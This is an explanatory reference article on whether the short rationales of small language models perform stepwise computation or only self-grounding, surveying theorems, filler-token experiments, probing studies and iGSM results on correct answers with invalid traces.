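# Whether the short rationales of small language models are reasoning or self-grounding, and what their errors reveal about confidence

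## What is a rationale in a small model, and what might it be doing?

A small language model is a text-generating program compact enough to run on a laptop or a phone. Here, "small" means up to about 10 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training; the largest open models have around a trillion. A small model often writes a few sentences of working before it answers a question, and doing so often improves the answer. Researchers call those sentences a chain of thought, a reasoning trace or a rationale.

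Rationales help small models, but it is less clear what they contribute. A rationale may carry out the steps of a solution, supply useful words as context, allow more computation, or explain an answer that the model had already fixed. The difference matters for deciding when to trust the model. If the steps produce the answer, incoherent steps should be a sign that the answer is wrong. If they do not, the answer may be right even when the steps are garbled, or wrong even when they are tidy.

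### From one token to the next

A language model takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software around the model picks one according to those probabilities, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again. Each run, called a forward pass, produces one token, so a hundred tokens take a hundred passes. The size of the model limits how much a single pass can compute.

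Whatever the model has written becomes input for what it writes next, alongside the user's question. A later pass can draw only on the tokens so far and the internal values the model computed while processing them. Those values could already contain an answer before the first word of the rationale appears.

The "thinking" modes of recent models work the same way. In *What Is Reasoning*, the programmer Armin Ronacher (2026) describes reasoning traces as ordinary text that the model has been trained to write into a scratchpad before its final answer. In OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS models, special markers separate the reasoning from the answer, and a parser sends each to a different place. A line in the system prompt, the instructions that precede the question, sets how much effort to spend. Some software turns thinking off by inserting the marker that ends it.

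*Position* (Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas, 2025) argues that correctness is a fair measure of a model after post-training, but an incidental property of a "base" model, which has had no post-training. Pretraining on web pages, books and code raises the probability of whatever token actually came next, whether or not the text is correct. The paper's example is a textbook that prints a wrong answer in order to explain the mistake. A model that continues an exam question with a wrong option, followed by the reason it is wrong, has therefore done what pretraining optimises for. Post-training then fits the model to responses that fulfil an instruction, to human preferences between responses, or to rewards for right answers. A nonsensical derivation from a base model is thus poor evidence that the model tried to derive anything and failed.

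### The conditioning formula

Suppose a person writes a 3-page letter to each of 2 friends twice a week. How many pages do they write in 52 weeks? A good rationale is "3 × 2 = 6 pages each time, 6 × 2 = 12 pages a week, 12 × 52 = 624 pages in all."

Write x for the question, r for the rationale and a for the final answer. Then

p(a|x) = Σ_r p(r|x) · p(a|x,r)

The left side is the probability that the model's final answer to question x is a. On the right, p(r|x) is the probability that the model writes rationale r, which is the product of the probabilities of r's tokens, each given the question and the tokens before it. In the next stage, the readout, the model answers with both the question and the rationale in its input, and p(a|x,r) is the probability that it answers a. Σ_r adds up the products over every rationale the model could write, including bad ones. If the model is asked to answer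 immediately, all the weight is on the empty rationale.

Suppose, for illustration, that the model writes the good working with probability 0.7 and then reads 624, the right answer, off it with probability 0.95. Otherwise it starts with "3 × 2 = 5", continues from there, and answers 624 with probability 0.05. Its chance of answering correctly is 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.68. That chance would rise if the model wrote the good working more often or read the answer off it more reliably.

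The formula is an identity of probability theory, so it holds whether the model computes or imitates, and we can't use it to tell which. The open question is which property of the rationale r changes p(a|x,r).

### Four accounts of the written steps

On the stepwise-computation account, the rationale works out intermediate results that the answer depends on, each building on the ones before it. A model that cannot get from the question to 624 in one pass may still be able to compute 3 × 2. It can then compute 6 × 2, because 6 is now in its input, and after that only 12 × 52 remains.

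In self-grounding, the rationale supplies words, facts or a candidate answer, and the model conditions on them without having to derive anything. "Pages a week" and "52" narrow down what sort of number the answer should be. Once the rationale contains a guess of 624, perhaps left over from a similar problem in the training data, the model is likely to repeat it. The "grounding" involves no outside evidence, since the model itself is the source. On this account, r affects the answer through its contents, regardless of the order of inference.

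On the extra-processing account, additional tokens help regardless of their content, so only the length of r matters. If the letter rationale takes thirty tokens, the model gets thirty more passes in which to work towards 624 internally, and thirty dots would help just as much.

The remaining possibility is that the rationale is an after-the-fact explanation. The model's internal values would already point to 624 by the end of the question, before it writes any steps. The rationale and answer would then agree because both come from the same earlier decision, and changing r would not change p(a|x,r). This account alone does not easily explain the original observation that writing a rationale improves answers, because a model that had already fixed its answer should do just as well when asked for it directly. It can be the whole explanation only where writing the rationale brings no gain.

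The accounts lead to different predictions about how a model's answer will change when an experimenter edits its rationale and feeds it back. This procedure is called a prefix intervention. For the letter question, the experimenter could put 12 × 52 first, or replace the working with dots. The experimenter could also change "6 × 2 = 12" to "6 × 2 = 14", delete everything after it and let the model finish.

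| Account | Steps shuffled | Steps replaced by filler | 12 changed to 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stepwise computation | Accuracy falls, most of all if the model must write 12 × 52 before it has worked out 12 | Accuracy falls to the level of an immediate answer | The error carries forward: 14 × 52 = 728 |
| Self-grounding | Little change, since the same words and numbers are present | Accuracy falls to the level of an immediate answer | Little or erratic change, unless the wrong number looks like a final answer; then the model repeats it |
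| Extra processing | No change | The gain survives if the filler is long enough | No change: 624 |
| After-the-fact explanation | No change | No change, and none if the text disappears altogether | 624 all the same, perhaps by way of a patched-up step |

How much an experiment can show depends on the edit. Changing the last number from 624 to 642 is a weak test because a model that computes and a model that grounds itself would both copy 642. No edit in the table cleanly separates extra processing from after-the-fact explanation unless the experimenter also measures accuracy with no rationale.

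More than one of these accounts can be true of the same rationale. A model might actually compute 6 and 12, then recognise the problem and jump to a remembered 624. Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's CoT*, found a similar mixture in GPT-OSS-20B, which is twice the size of the largest models considered small here. They had it add pairs of three-digit numbers in stages (111 + 400 = 511, 511 + 30 = 541, 541 + 5 = 546) and altered a number in one stage. Over 256 problems, the next thing the model wrote followed the altered number 39.3% of the time on average. When it only had to copy the finished sum, it copied the altered sum about half the time and otherwise wrote the original.

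Kang and colleagues then let the model continue freely and read 60 of the continuations. In 73.3% of them, the model openly corrected the error, and in 3.3% it carried the error through to a consistent wrong answer. In the remaining 23.3%, it reached the right answer by ignoring its own steps or by inventing extra ones, as when it was given a false start on 252 + 175 and wrote 252 + 500 − 325.

When Kang and colleagues swapped in the altered value inside the network, the model mostly followed it if the swap came in layers 5 to 19, and mostly kept to the original if it came earlier or later. They suggest that early layers detect a faulty number and that the model then routes around it. If so, a model that still answers 624 when the 12 is changed to 14 may have been using the 12 before the edit, and an unchanged answer after any edit of this sort is weaker evidence for after-the-fact explanation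 than it seems.

### Four tests of reasoning

Chan and colleagues define reasoning as "the process of drawing conclusions based on existing information", which is sensible but too broad to test. The following sections use four narrower tests. Their selection and order, roughly from least to most demanding, are this reference's own.

1. The text makes new problems solvable: with a rationale, the model gets questions right that it gets wrong without one.
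2. The steps are valid: each follows from the problem and from earlier steps.
3. The answer depends on the steps: change one, and the answer changes to match.
4. The ability carries over to harder problems, such as ones that need more steps than the examples did.

A model can pass one of these and fail another. If dots raised accuracy, they would make new problems solvable without containing any reasoning steps. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) includes an example in which LaMDA, Google's 137-billion-parameter model, reached a right answer through invalid steps. The problem was to find how many of 36 sunbathing penguins remain after a third go swimming and another third go to eat. The model calculated that there were 12 swimmers and 12 eaters, then answered 12 without subtracting either group from 36.

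The same paper shows that a small model's gain from writing a rationale can fail to carry over to slightly longer problems. In one task, the model joins the last letters of the words in a name. Given worked examples with two-word names, the 8-billion-parameter version of Google's PaLM rose from 2.6% correct to about 18% on names of that length when it wrote out the steps. It scored zero on three-word names and 0.2% on four-word names, while the 540-billion-parameter version scored 94.8% and 63.0%.

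### From fluent nonsense to contest mathematics

The poor reputation of small models' rationales also began with that 2022 paper. Wei and colleagues put a few questions with worked solutions before each new question, then compared the results with those from the same prompt without the working. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems much like the letter question, the largest models improved a great deal. GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters rose from 15.6% to 46.9%. Small models got worse, with the 6.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 falling from 4.0% to 2.4%, LaMDA at 8 billion from 3.2% to 1.6%, and PaLM at 8 billion from 4.9% to 4.1%. Wei and colleagues reported that smaller models wrote "fluent but illogical chains of thought" and that gains appeared only at around 100 billion parameters.

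Their own results are somewhat more mixed. The 8-billion-parameter PaLM's score fell on GSM8K but rose on all four other arithmetic sets, for example from 26.2% to 30.5% on MAWPS, a collection of mostly easier word problems.

Fluent errors explain only part of the failure. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, the 350-million-parameter GPT-3 dropped from 20.6% to 0.9% when it wrote a rationale. Blind guessing would get about half of these questions right, so bad logic alone cannot explain the drop. The model must usually have produced no usable yes or no. Wei and colleagues explain in an appendix that small models often repeated themselves or never reached a final answer that a program could parse. The 2022 results already contain both kinds of failure that matter for confidence: fluent errors, which read as well as right answers, and visible breakdowns, which a simple program can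 catch.

They also include an early attempt to decide between the accounts, though only at large scale. LaMDA 137B solved 6.5% of GSM8K problems when it answered directly and 14.3% when it wrote a rationale first. It solved 6.4% when dots replaced the steps and 6.1% when the rationale came after the answer. For this model, which had not been trained on dots, neither extra forward passes nor a general activation of relevant knowledge accounted for the gain.

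At the end of 2022, the survey *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* treated reasoning as an ability that seems to emerge with scale, and suggested that large models might be better suited to general reasoning problems than small models trained for specific tasks. Distillation made much of that advice outdated. A large "teacher" model writes rationales for many questions, and developers discard those that end in a wrong answer, then train a small "student" model to predict the rest token by token. In the formula, this shifts p(r|x) towards rationales that look like the teacher's. It also trains the readout, because the answer comes at the end of the same text. The procedure doesn't check whether the student's answer depends on the student's steps.

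Small models built for reasoning followed. *MobileLLM-R1* (Zhao, Chang and colleagues, 2026) credits Qwen3-0.6B and the distilled DeepSeek models with challenging the belief that reasoning needs a large model. The paper's own model has 950 million parameters and scores 15.5% on AIME, an American mathematics contest for secondary-school pupils. Zhao and colleagues report that two somewhat larger models of an older type, OLMo-2-1.48B and SmolLM-2-1.7B, scored 0.6% and 0.3%.

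By mid-2026, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) had reported in *VibeThinker-3B* that a 3-billion-parameter model scored 94.3% on that year's AIME contest, averaged over 64 attempts at each problem. This matched DeepSeek V3.2, which has 671 billion parameters. They started from a small coding model, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B. Strong teacher models wrote several different solutions to each problem, and filters removed repetitive text, wrong answers and plainly invalid steps. A later round of imitation used only hard problems with solutions of at least 5,000 tokens.

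The next stage was reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts each problem many times and training strengthens the responses that earned a reward. Xu and colleagues gave the most weight to problems the model solved about half the time, because it learns little from problems it always or never solves.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | AIME 2026 | GPQA-Diamond (science) | LiveCodeBench v6 (programming) | Figures from |
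|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VibeThinker-3B | 3 | 94.3 | 70.2 | 80.2 | Xu and colleagues |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 4 | 84.0 | 76.2 | 62.0 | Xu and colleagues |
| SmolLM3 | 3 | 41.0 | 41.7 | 29.1 | Xu and colleagues |
| Gemma 4 12B | 12 | 77.5 | 78.8 | 72.0 | Xu and colleagues |
| LFM3-1.7B | 1.7 | – | 63.4 | 73.5 | Liquid AI |
| MiniCPM5-2B | 2.5 | – | 65.2 | 70.5 | Liquid AI |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 8 | – | 57.9 | 71.0 | Liquid AI |

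The lower rows come from Liquid AI's *Introducing LFM3* (October 2026), which announces a 1.7-billion-parameter model that outscores Qwen3.5-4B at programming but trails it in science. VibeThinker-3B has the same profile. Xu and colleagues explain this by supposing that multi-step problem solving compresses well into few parameters while world knowledge does not. That would limit self-grounding in particular, since a model cannot ground itself in a fact it never stored.

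A model that knows less can still be better at admitting what it doesn't know, though. On AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge, LFM3-1.7B got 7% of answers right and scored 93% for avoiding invented answers, while Qwen3.5-4B got 16% right and scored 14%.

Other developers are working at the same scale. The model card for *Nanbeige4.1-3B* describes another 3-billion-parameter model built with fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and reports that it reliably solves AIME problems correctly. NVIDIA (2026) built its Nemotron 3.5 Bolt on Gemma 4 E4B and made the rationale optional. Users can switch reasoning on for complex requests, off for speed, or limit its length. The newest Qwen generation does not yet include a model this small. Its first open-weight model, released on 4 December, has 35 billion parameters and uses about 3 billion of them at a time, according to the Taiwanese newspaper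 自由時報's *阿里千問Qwen4首款開放權重模型登場！支援百萬Token、24GB顯卡也能跑* (2026).

These scores show that small models can reach right answers to hard problems after writing at length. They don't settle the other tests, partly because of how the models are trained. In VibeThinker's mathematics training, the reward depends mainly on the final answer, so a rationale with a bad step that still happens to reach the right answer gets as much reward as a sound one.

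However, the same developers do improve results with an optional procedure that inspects the steps. The model makes 32 attempts at a problem, extracts five key claims from each and tries to refute them. Each attempt then gets a vote equal to the share of its claims that survive, raised to the fifth power, so one refuted claim in five cuts the vote to about a third (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). The AIME score rises from 94.3% to 97.1%. Voting over many attempts tends to help by itself, so it is unclear how much of the rise comes from checking the claims.

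## Why can extra text help a model of fixed size?

A transformer, the kind of neural network behind almost every current language model, sends each token through the same number of layers however hard the question is. If a question needs more consecutive operations than one pass can perform, the model must either find a shortcut or write down an intermediate result, which gives it another pass that builds on the first.

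### A chain of additions by hand

Each layer of the model gathers and transforms information from the current and earlier positions in the text. A layer can use only the output of the layer below it, so information moves up one layer at a time.

Suppose the task is to start with 7 and add the current number's last digit to it four times. The additions are 7 + 7 = 14, 14 + 4 = 18, 18 + 8 = 26 and 26 + 6 = 32. Each addition after the first has to wait for the previous result, because that result's last digit is the amount to add. Suppose also that a model has two layers, each able to do one addition. If it must answer immediately, it reaches 14 in the first layer and 18 in the second, and has no layers left for the other two additions. If it writes 18 first, the next pass starts from 18 and reaches 32.

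Adding dots would not help this model. At each dot, the second layer can use only what the first layer produced at that position or earlier ones. The first layer gets only as far as 14, so the second layer gets no further than 18, however many dots there are. The first layer can use the second layer's result only if the model writes it out.

Some chains need fewer sequential steps than they appear to. The sum 7 + 4 + 8 + 6 contains three additions, but the model could compute 7 + 4 and 8 + 6 in parallel in the first layer and add the results in the second. Even the last-digit task has a shortcut, because after the first step the last digits repeat in the cycle 4, 8, 6, 2, so every four further steps add 20. A model that had learned this could skip most of the steps.

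### What the theorems prove

Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, turned the argument into theorems. One of their tasks is to evaluate a bracketed arithmetic expression, with all values taken modulo a prime number so that they stay in a fixed range. For any number of layers L and any polynomial Q, there is an expression length n at which no transformer with L layers and width up to Q(n) can answer every expression directly. If the transformer writes out a derivation first, five layers are enough, and the width need not grow with n. Each line of the derivation copies the expression with one more operation carried out.

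The impossibility half rests on a widely believed but unproved conjecture about circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates. TC⁰ is the class of problems that circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size can solve when their gates may include majority votes. The conjecture is that circuits whose depth grows with the logarithm of the input length can solve problems outside TC⁰.

*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives a more general construction, in which a transformer of fixed depth can simulate any circuit of T gates by writing T tokens, one per gate. On each pass, the model looks up the next gate's inputs, computes the gate's output and writes it down.

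*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) is about how much text a model needs. Some of its results assume a slightly idealised transformer.

| Written steps for an input of n tokens | If n = 1,000 | What the transformer can compute |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | About 10 | Little more; Merrill and Sabharwal found no concrete problem where this many steps would help |
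| About n | About 1,000 | Anything a finite-state machine can, such as tracking a position through a list of moves |
| A polynomial in n, such as n² | 1,000,000 | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

A more recent overview, *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), reports similar findings. Essentially all known results place transformers without a rationale inside TC⁰, but transformers that can write unlimited steps can simulate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer.

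### What the theorems leave open

These results show that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them, a limit that Feng and colleagues acknowledge. Their experiments provide some evidence that it can. Feng and colleagues trained three-layer transformers of roughly 2 million parameters on a million worked solutions per task. The models came close to perfect accuracy on arithmetic, linear equations and two standard programming problems, while models trained to answer directly mostly stayed below 60%, even with more layers. After training on expressions with up to 15 operators, a three-layer model also did well on expressions with 16 to 18.

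A model trained on worked solutions gets more information than one trained on answers, so it might do better for that reason alone. To control for this, Li and colleagues trained a third group of models to predict the intermediate results without ever feeding those results back in as input. One task, combining a series of shuffles of five objects, has no known parallel shortcut. Only the models that received their own intermediate results as input solved it well. Without a rationale, accuracy was mostly around 20%, about what guessing among five objects would give. On sums modulo 7, which a model can compute in parallel, shallow models in the third group also did well at moderate lengths.

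The theorems also concern what happens as inputs grow without limit, which may have little to do with a school word problem. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) discusses a related theorem by Chen, Peng and Wu, which guarantees that a model of depth L fails when B ≤ n^(2^(−4L)), where n is the input length and B is the number of attention heads times their dimension times the bits of precision. For L = 1 and a modest B of 1,000, the input would have to be at least 1,000¹⁶ = 10⁴⁸ tokens long for the theorem to apply. The letter problem in the previous section takes three multiplications, and many small models have dozens of layers. No theorem shows that such a model needs to write anything down, but it may still need to, because training may never have taught its layers to multiply 12 by 52 and use the product within one pass.

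The clearest evidence for stepwise computation comes from tasks where theorists know the highest accuracy a model can reach without text. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) trained small transformers from scratch to combine long series of operations like the shuffles above. With a rationale, they were right every time, at every input length. Erasing the rationale reduced accuracy to chance. Models trained without one dropped to the predicted ceiling once the input was too long for their depth. The paper also proves that a rationale which lifts accuracy above the ceiling must contain tokens that build on one another, over a number of steps that grows with the input. For those tasks, such a rationale cannot be merely padding or an after-the-fact explanation, though its tokens need not be readable.

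### Would any tokens do?

The dots that Wei and colleagues gave LaMDA in 2022 were an early test of the extra-processing account, and they did not improve the model's accuracy. Li and colleagues say their theory explains this finding, since a dot carries no result back to the model's first layer.

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, ran a more thorough version on a 175-billion-parameter assistant. They replaced its rationale with strings of dots, ranging from no dots to the length of the longest of 100 rationales for the question. The dots did not improve the assistant's performance. *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (2025) interprets this as a sign that a model must learn to use filler before it can benefit from it.

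Training can teach a model to use extra tokens. Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Think before you speak*, inserted a pause token at random places in the pretraining text. They left the pauses out of the prediction targets, so the model learned to use pauses without learning to write them. With pauses in both pretraining and fine-tuning, a 1-billion-parameter model improved on eight of nine tasks. It gained 18 points on SQuAD, where the answer is a phrase in a given passage, but only 1 point on GSM8K.

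This pattern fits the depth argument. Filler gives the model more positions to work in parallel, which should help with searching a passage more than with a chain of calculations. It should also help with the task in *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024), which is to decide whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero, because a model can check each triple independently. The paper's 34-million-parameter model learned to solve such problems with dots where it failed without them, but only after training on specially constructed data.

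What dots can do is limited even with ideal training. According to *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025), a transformer with a polynomial number of dots stays within TC⁰. The paper also considers parity, which is whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones. A written tally needs about as many steps as there are bits, while the number of dots needed would grow faster than any polynomial in the string's length. However, that proof covers an idealised transformer whose attention picks out one position at a time. Ordinary attention can average over many positions, and Li and colleagues report that a single layer is enough for parity in practice.

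Later work found that very large models benefit from filler without special training. In *Reading Between the Dots* (2026), Kimi K2.5, a model with about a trillion parameters, solved 28.7% of small systems of equations when it answered at once, 39.2% after writing 25 dots and 45.8% after counting through 25 tokens. Filler placed before the question did not help, presumably because the model had not yet read the question.

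The choice of filler can greatly affect accuracy, though. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a model's accuracy on multiplication fell from 90.6% to almost zero when the filler was the names of animals, fruits or colours, partly because animal names made it abandon the short answer format. When the model scored zero without filler, adding filler did not raise its score.

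Prasad, Joshi and colleagues (2026) make the most direct comparison for small models in *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality*. They fine-tuned two sizes of Google's Gemma 3 on the same GSM8K questions, with different kinds of text before the answer. In some versions, they added unrelated steps from other problems to a short rationale.

| What the model learned to write | Mean length in tokens | Gemma 3 1B, % correct | Gemma 3 4B, % correct |
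|---|---|---|---|
| The answer alone | 9 | 3.6 | 14.9 |
| Filler, then the answer | 23 | 5.3 | 16.5 |
| Terse equations | 43 | 9.0 | 44.6 |
| A short rationale | 94 | 18.0 | 59.0 |
| The same with 2 unrelated steps | 290 | 10.5 | 50.1 |
| The same with 4 unrelated steps | 485 | 4.8 | 41.3 |
| The same with 8 unrelated steps | 879 | 2.4 | 23.0 |

Filler raised accuracy by less than 2 points at either model size. Twenty more tokens, used for equations, raised the 4B model's accuracy from 16.5% to 44.6%. The filler was short, so the experiment doesn't rule out a larger gain from hundreds of dots. But in the bottom rows, accuracy fell sharply as the text grew ninefold, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that length is what matters. With eight unrelated steps, the 1B model did worse than with no rationale.

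Prasad and colleagues suggest that rationales help because a good one makes the task easier to learn. They measured how many adjustable parameters fine-tuning needed before the 4B model reached 63% accuracy on its training questions. It needed 3.9 million with short rationales and the largest number they tried with answers alone. This explanation is compatible with the depth argument, since a series of small steps should be easier to fit than one large step from question to answer. It also means that some of the gain from rationales may arise during training, rather than from the extra passes when the model answers.

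Extra text can also lower accuracy. On a group of puzzles that included counting rectangles and continuing number sequences, the 4B model averaged 61.9% when it answered immediately and 51.9% with a short rationale. A later section covers dummy traces in factual recall, which are a separate case.

### Features inside two Pythia models

In *How Does Chain of Thought Think?*, Chen, Plaat and van Stein looked for the effect of step-by-step prompting inside the network. They used two models from the research group EleutherAI, Pythia-70M (70 million parameters, 6 layers) and Pythia-2.8B (2.8 billion parameters, 32 layers). They gave each model GSM8K problems both alone and after three worked examples.

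A layer's activity is a long list of numbers, most of which have no clear meaning on their own. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that learns to rewrite this list as a combination of a few "features" from a large dictionary. In feature patching, the researchers run the model on the bare problem, replace some of its features with the values from the run with worked examples, convert the result back into layer activity, and let the remaining layers finish. They then measure how the log-probability of the right answer changes.

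The effect appeared only in the larger model, Pythia-2.8B, where patching consistently made the right answer more probable. In one setting, patching two features raised the right answer's log-probability by more than 3.2, which multiplies the probability by about 25 if the logarithm is natural. In Pythia-70M, patching sometimes raised the probability and sometimes lowered it, and patching more features tended to make the results worse. The authors conclude that step-by-step prompting produces features that affect the answer, but only in a sufficiently large model.

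This result is weaker evidence about rationales than it seems, because Chen and colleagues took the activity from layer 2 at the last token of the input, before the model had written anything. The experiment shows that worked examples in the prompt change how the larger model processes a question, but leaves open whether the model uses steps it writes itself. Randomly chosen features also often helped more than the ones that differed most between the two runs. Chen and colleagues infer that the useful information is widely spread, but patching may instead make the model more likely to give numerical answers without carrying anything specific to the problem. The study also compared only two model sizes, one forty times larger than the other, so it can't locate a size threshold.

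### When traces come to match answers

In *The Kinetics of Reasoning*, Pengmei, Mavromatis and colleagues (2025) tracked the relation between steps and answers during training. They trained 12-layer transformers with roughly 85 million parameters from scratch on invented facts about 1,000 entities. The models saw every individual fact but practised combining facts for only 90% of the entities. The researchers then tested whether the models could combine facts about the remaining 10%.

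The benefit of a written trace depended on the task. Accuracy at picking the largest of three values was 96% with a trace and 91% without one. For sorting three entities, it was 92% with a trace and 18% without. For following two relations in a row, such as from a person to an employer to a city, it was 100% with a trace and zero without. This is roughly the order we would expect from the depth argument, with the largest gain where one lookup depends on the result of another.

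A fourth task shows where written steps stop helping. The model had to list the entities that met each of two conditions and then name the one on both lists. It wrote the lists correctly 93% of the time but named the right entity only 1% of the time. Even with the necessary information in the text, the model could rarely do the readout, which required comparing the lists.

Pengmei and colleagues measured the share of outputs that had a correct answer but a wrong trace. On the comparison and sorting tasks, this share was near zero at first, when the model could produce neither correct traces nor correct answers. It rose in the middle of training and fell back late in runs of up to 200,000 steps. On harder versions of the tasks, it rose higher and took longer to fall. Sorting accuracy reached half its eventual maximum after about 55,000 steps with three entities and 118,000 with five.

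The authors interpret the gap as a phase in which the model takes shortcuts to the answer. Part of the gap may simply come from guessing, since a model that has learned only to name one of the three entities in the question will pick the largest a third of the time, whatever its trace contains. For sorting, they gave partial credit for answers but required a perfect match for the full output, which produces a gap by itself. The closing of the gap is also weaker evidence than it looks, because a correct trace and a correct answer can occur together without one causing the other. Still, the result suggests that small models with little training on rationales may produce useful answers well before they produce useful steps.

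### Tokens as the state of a computation

If written tokens carry results from one pass to the next, they need not do so in plain English. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025) base their account of reasoning text on this point in *State over Tokens*. They ask the reader to imagine solving a problem on a whiteboard while losing all memory every ten seconds. In each interval you can read the board and add one word. You would write down whatever you needed to continue, perhaps in abbreviations nobody else would understand, and you would leave most of your thinking unwritten.

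On this view, only the text carries the computation from one pass to the next. Software stores internal values from earlier passes to save time, but the model could recompute them all from the tokens.

It follows that the text may be incomplete and that its symbols may not mean what they seem to. Levy and colleagues illustrate both points with the Catalan numbers 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42, where each number depends on all the earlier ones. A program could compute two numbers at a time and write only the second, just as the two-layer model above could write 18 and 32 and leave out 14 and 26. A program could also add 10 to everything it writes and subtract 10 from everything it reads. Its record would be 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52, which would look wrong to a reader even though the program computes the sequence correctly.

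This argument shows only that models could stray so far from ordinary meaning. Levy and colleagues acknowledge that pretraining on human text may instead incline a model to compute in ways that match what the words say. Distillation from readable solutions should push a small model in the same direction, while rewarding only the final answer does not keep the steps tied to that meaning. *Thinking Without Words* (2026) describes a model deliberately trained to produce an unreadable trace of "abstract tokens". Levy and colleagues also cite models that learned from irrelevant traces and still answered correctly, and the next section covers models trained on shuffled or swapped ones.

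Stepwise computation in plain words is the special case in which the code happens to be English and arithmetic. Three kinds of evidence could show whether a given model is an example of it:

- **Rewording.** If "14" becomes "fourteen" or "twice seven", a model that uses the ordinary meaning should reach the same answer. A private code might not survive the change.
- **Handing over.** A rationale in plain words should help an unrelated model about as much as it helps the one that wrote it.
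- **Editing.** If 14 becomes 15 in the last-digit task, ordinary arithmetic leads to 15 + 5 = 20, and the number then stays at 20. A model with a private code should respond just as systematically, but in a way that the visible numbers don't predict.

Failure on the first two would be ambiguous, since a model may do worse with a paraphrase or another model's style just because the wording is unfamiliar. The self-correction that Kang and colleagues observed complicates the third. The most convincing evidence for a private code would be a rule for decoding it, such as "subtract 10", that predicts the model's responses to new edits better than the plain reading does.

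## Are the steps valid when every step can be checked?

It is hard to tell whether every step of a rationale written in ordinary prose follows from the problem and the earlier steps. Two readers may disagree about what "so that makes twice as many" refers to. A program that generates synthetic problems can check a model's working line by line without relying on a reader's interpretation, because it records which quantities each solution needs and how they depend on one another.

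Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) built such a generator, called iGSM, for *Physics of Language Models*, a study of how small models learn school mathematics. They concluded that the models learn to reason and plan. Two years later, another team trained almost identical models on the same kind of problem and was much more sceptical of the written steps.

### A worked problem and its checker

The later team, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, illustrate iGSM with a problem about manatees. It states four facts in random order:

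- Each manatee has as many salivary glands as each salt marsh has manatees.
- Each manatee has 18 ilea (the ileum is part of the small intestine).
- Each estuary has 2 walruses.
- The number of manatees in each salt marsh is 3 more than the number of ilea in each manatee.

How many organs does a salt marsh have? All arithmetic is modulo 23, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 23. The solution takes five operations:

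1. Ilea per manatee: w = 18.
2. Manatees per salt marsh: A = 3 + w = 21.
3. Salivary glands per manatee: Q = A = 21.
4. Organs per manatee: m = Q + w = 39, which becomes 16.
5. Organs per salt marsh: z = A × m = 21 × 16 = 336, which becomes 14.

The walruses are a distraction. The problem doesn't give a formula for steps 4 and 5, so the model has to have learned that ilea and salivary glands are both organs.

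The checker first parses the trace. It then checks that every symbol is defined before it is used, that each step uses exactly the quantities it should, that the arithmetic is right, and that the last step defines the quantity in the question. Writing 21 × 16 = 15 would fail the arithmetic check. Writing A + w instead of Q + w in step 4 would also fail, even though A and Q are both 21, because the checker compares the quantities and not their values.

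The checker's one gap is that it does not test how a step combines its quantities. In one problem, a model multiplied the number of crocodiles by the number of bones in a lizard, and the number of lizards by the number of bones in a crocodile. Its trace passed even though its answer was wrong.

### The case for learned planning

Ye and colleagues trained 12-layer GPT-2-style models from scratch, only on iGSM problems and their solutions. In the easier of two problem families, the training problems had at most 15 operations. The models could not realistically have memorised the solutions, because problems with 15 operations have at least 7 billion solution patterns, and the researchers kept the test patterns out of the training data.

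Even so, the model did well on problems longer than any it had trained on. It solved 99.1% of problems with 15 operations, 91.8% with 20 and 76.8% with 23. A solution counted only if every step passed the checker.

Its solutions also almost never included an unnecessary step, which Ye and colleagues took as a sign of planning. To leave out the walruses, a model must have some way to identify them as irrelevant to the organs before it writes.

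They then looked for the plan inside the network using probes, which are small classifiers trained to predict a fact from a model's internal values. After the model had read the question but before it had written anything, a probe could predict whether the solution would need a given quantity. It was right 99.8% of the time at 15 operations and 94.7% at 23. Another probe could predict which quantities depended on which before the model had seen a question, although no training solution required working that out. The same probes did much worse on an untrained network, so the information probably came from the model's training and not from the probe's.

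The probes also predicted some errors before the model made them. When a model wrote an unnecessary step in the harder problem family, the probe had already wrongly marked the quantity computed in that step as necessary about four times in five. The choice of steps therefore seems largely settled before the writing starts. This doesn't mean the answer is settled too, because a model can have a list of what to compute without having computed it.

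### Right answers with invalid traces

Ye and colleagues counted only fully valid solutions, so their scores don't measure how often a right answer follows a faulty trace. Puduppully and colleagues repeated the training with 124-million-parameter models and scored answers and traces separately on 4,096 problems at each level.

| | 15 operations | 20 operations | 23 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 4,047 | 3,410 | 2,376 |
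| Right answers with an invalid trace | 20 (0.5%) | 256 (7.5%) | 750 (31.6%) |
| Of those invalid traces, how many pass every surface check | 19 (95.0%) | 200 (78.1%) | 384 (51.2%) |

A surface check uses only the trace to test whether it parses, defines its symbols and gets its arithmetic right. On problems with 23 operations, about one in six correct answers came with a trace that passed these checks but contained errors that only showed up when it was compared with the problem.

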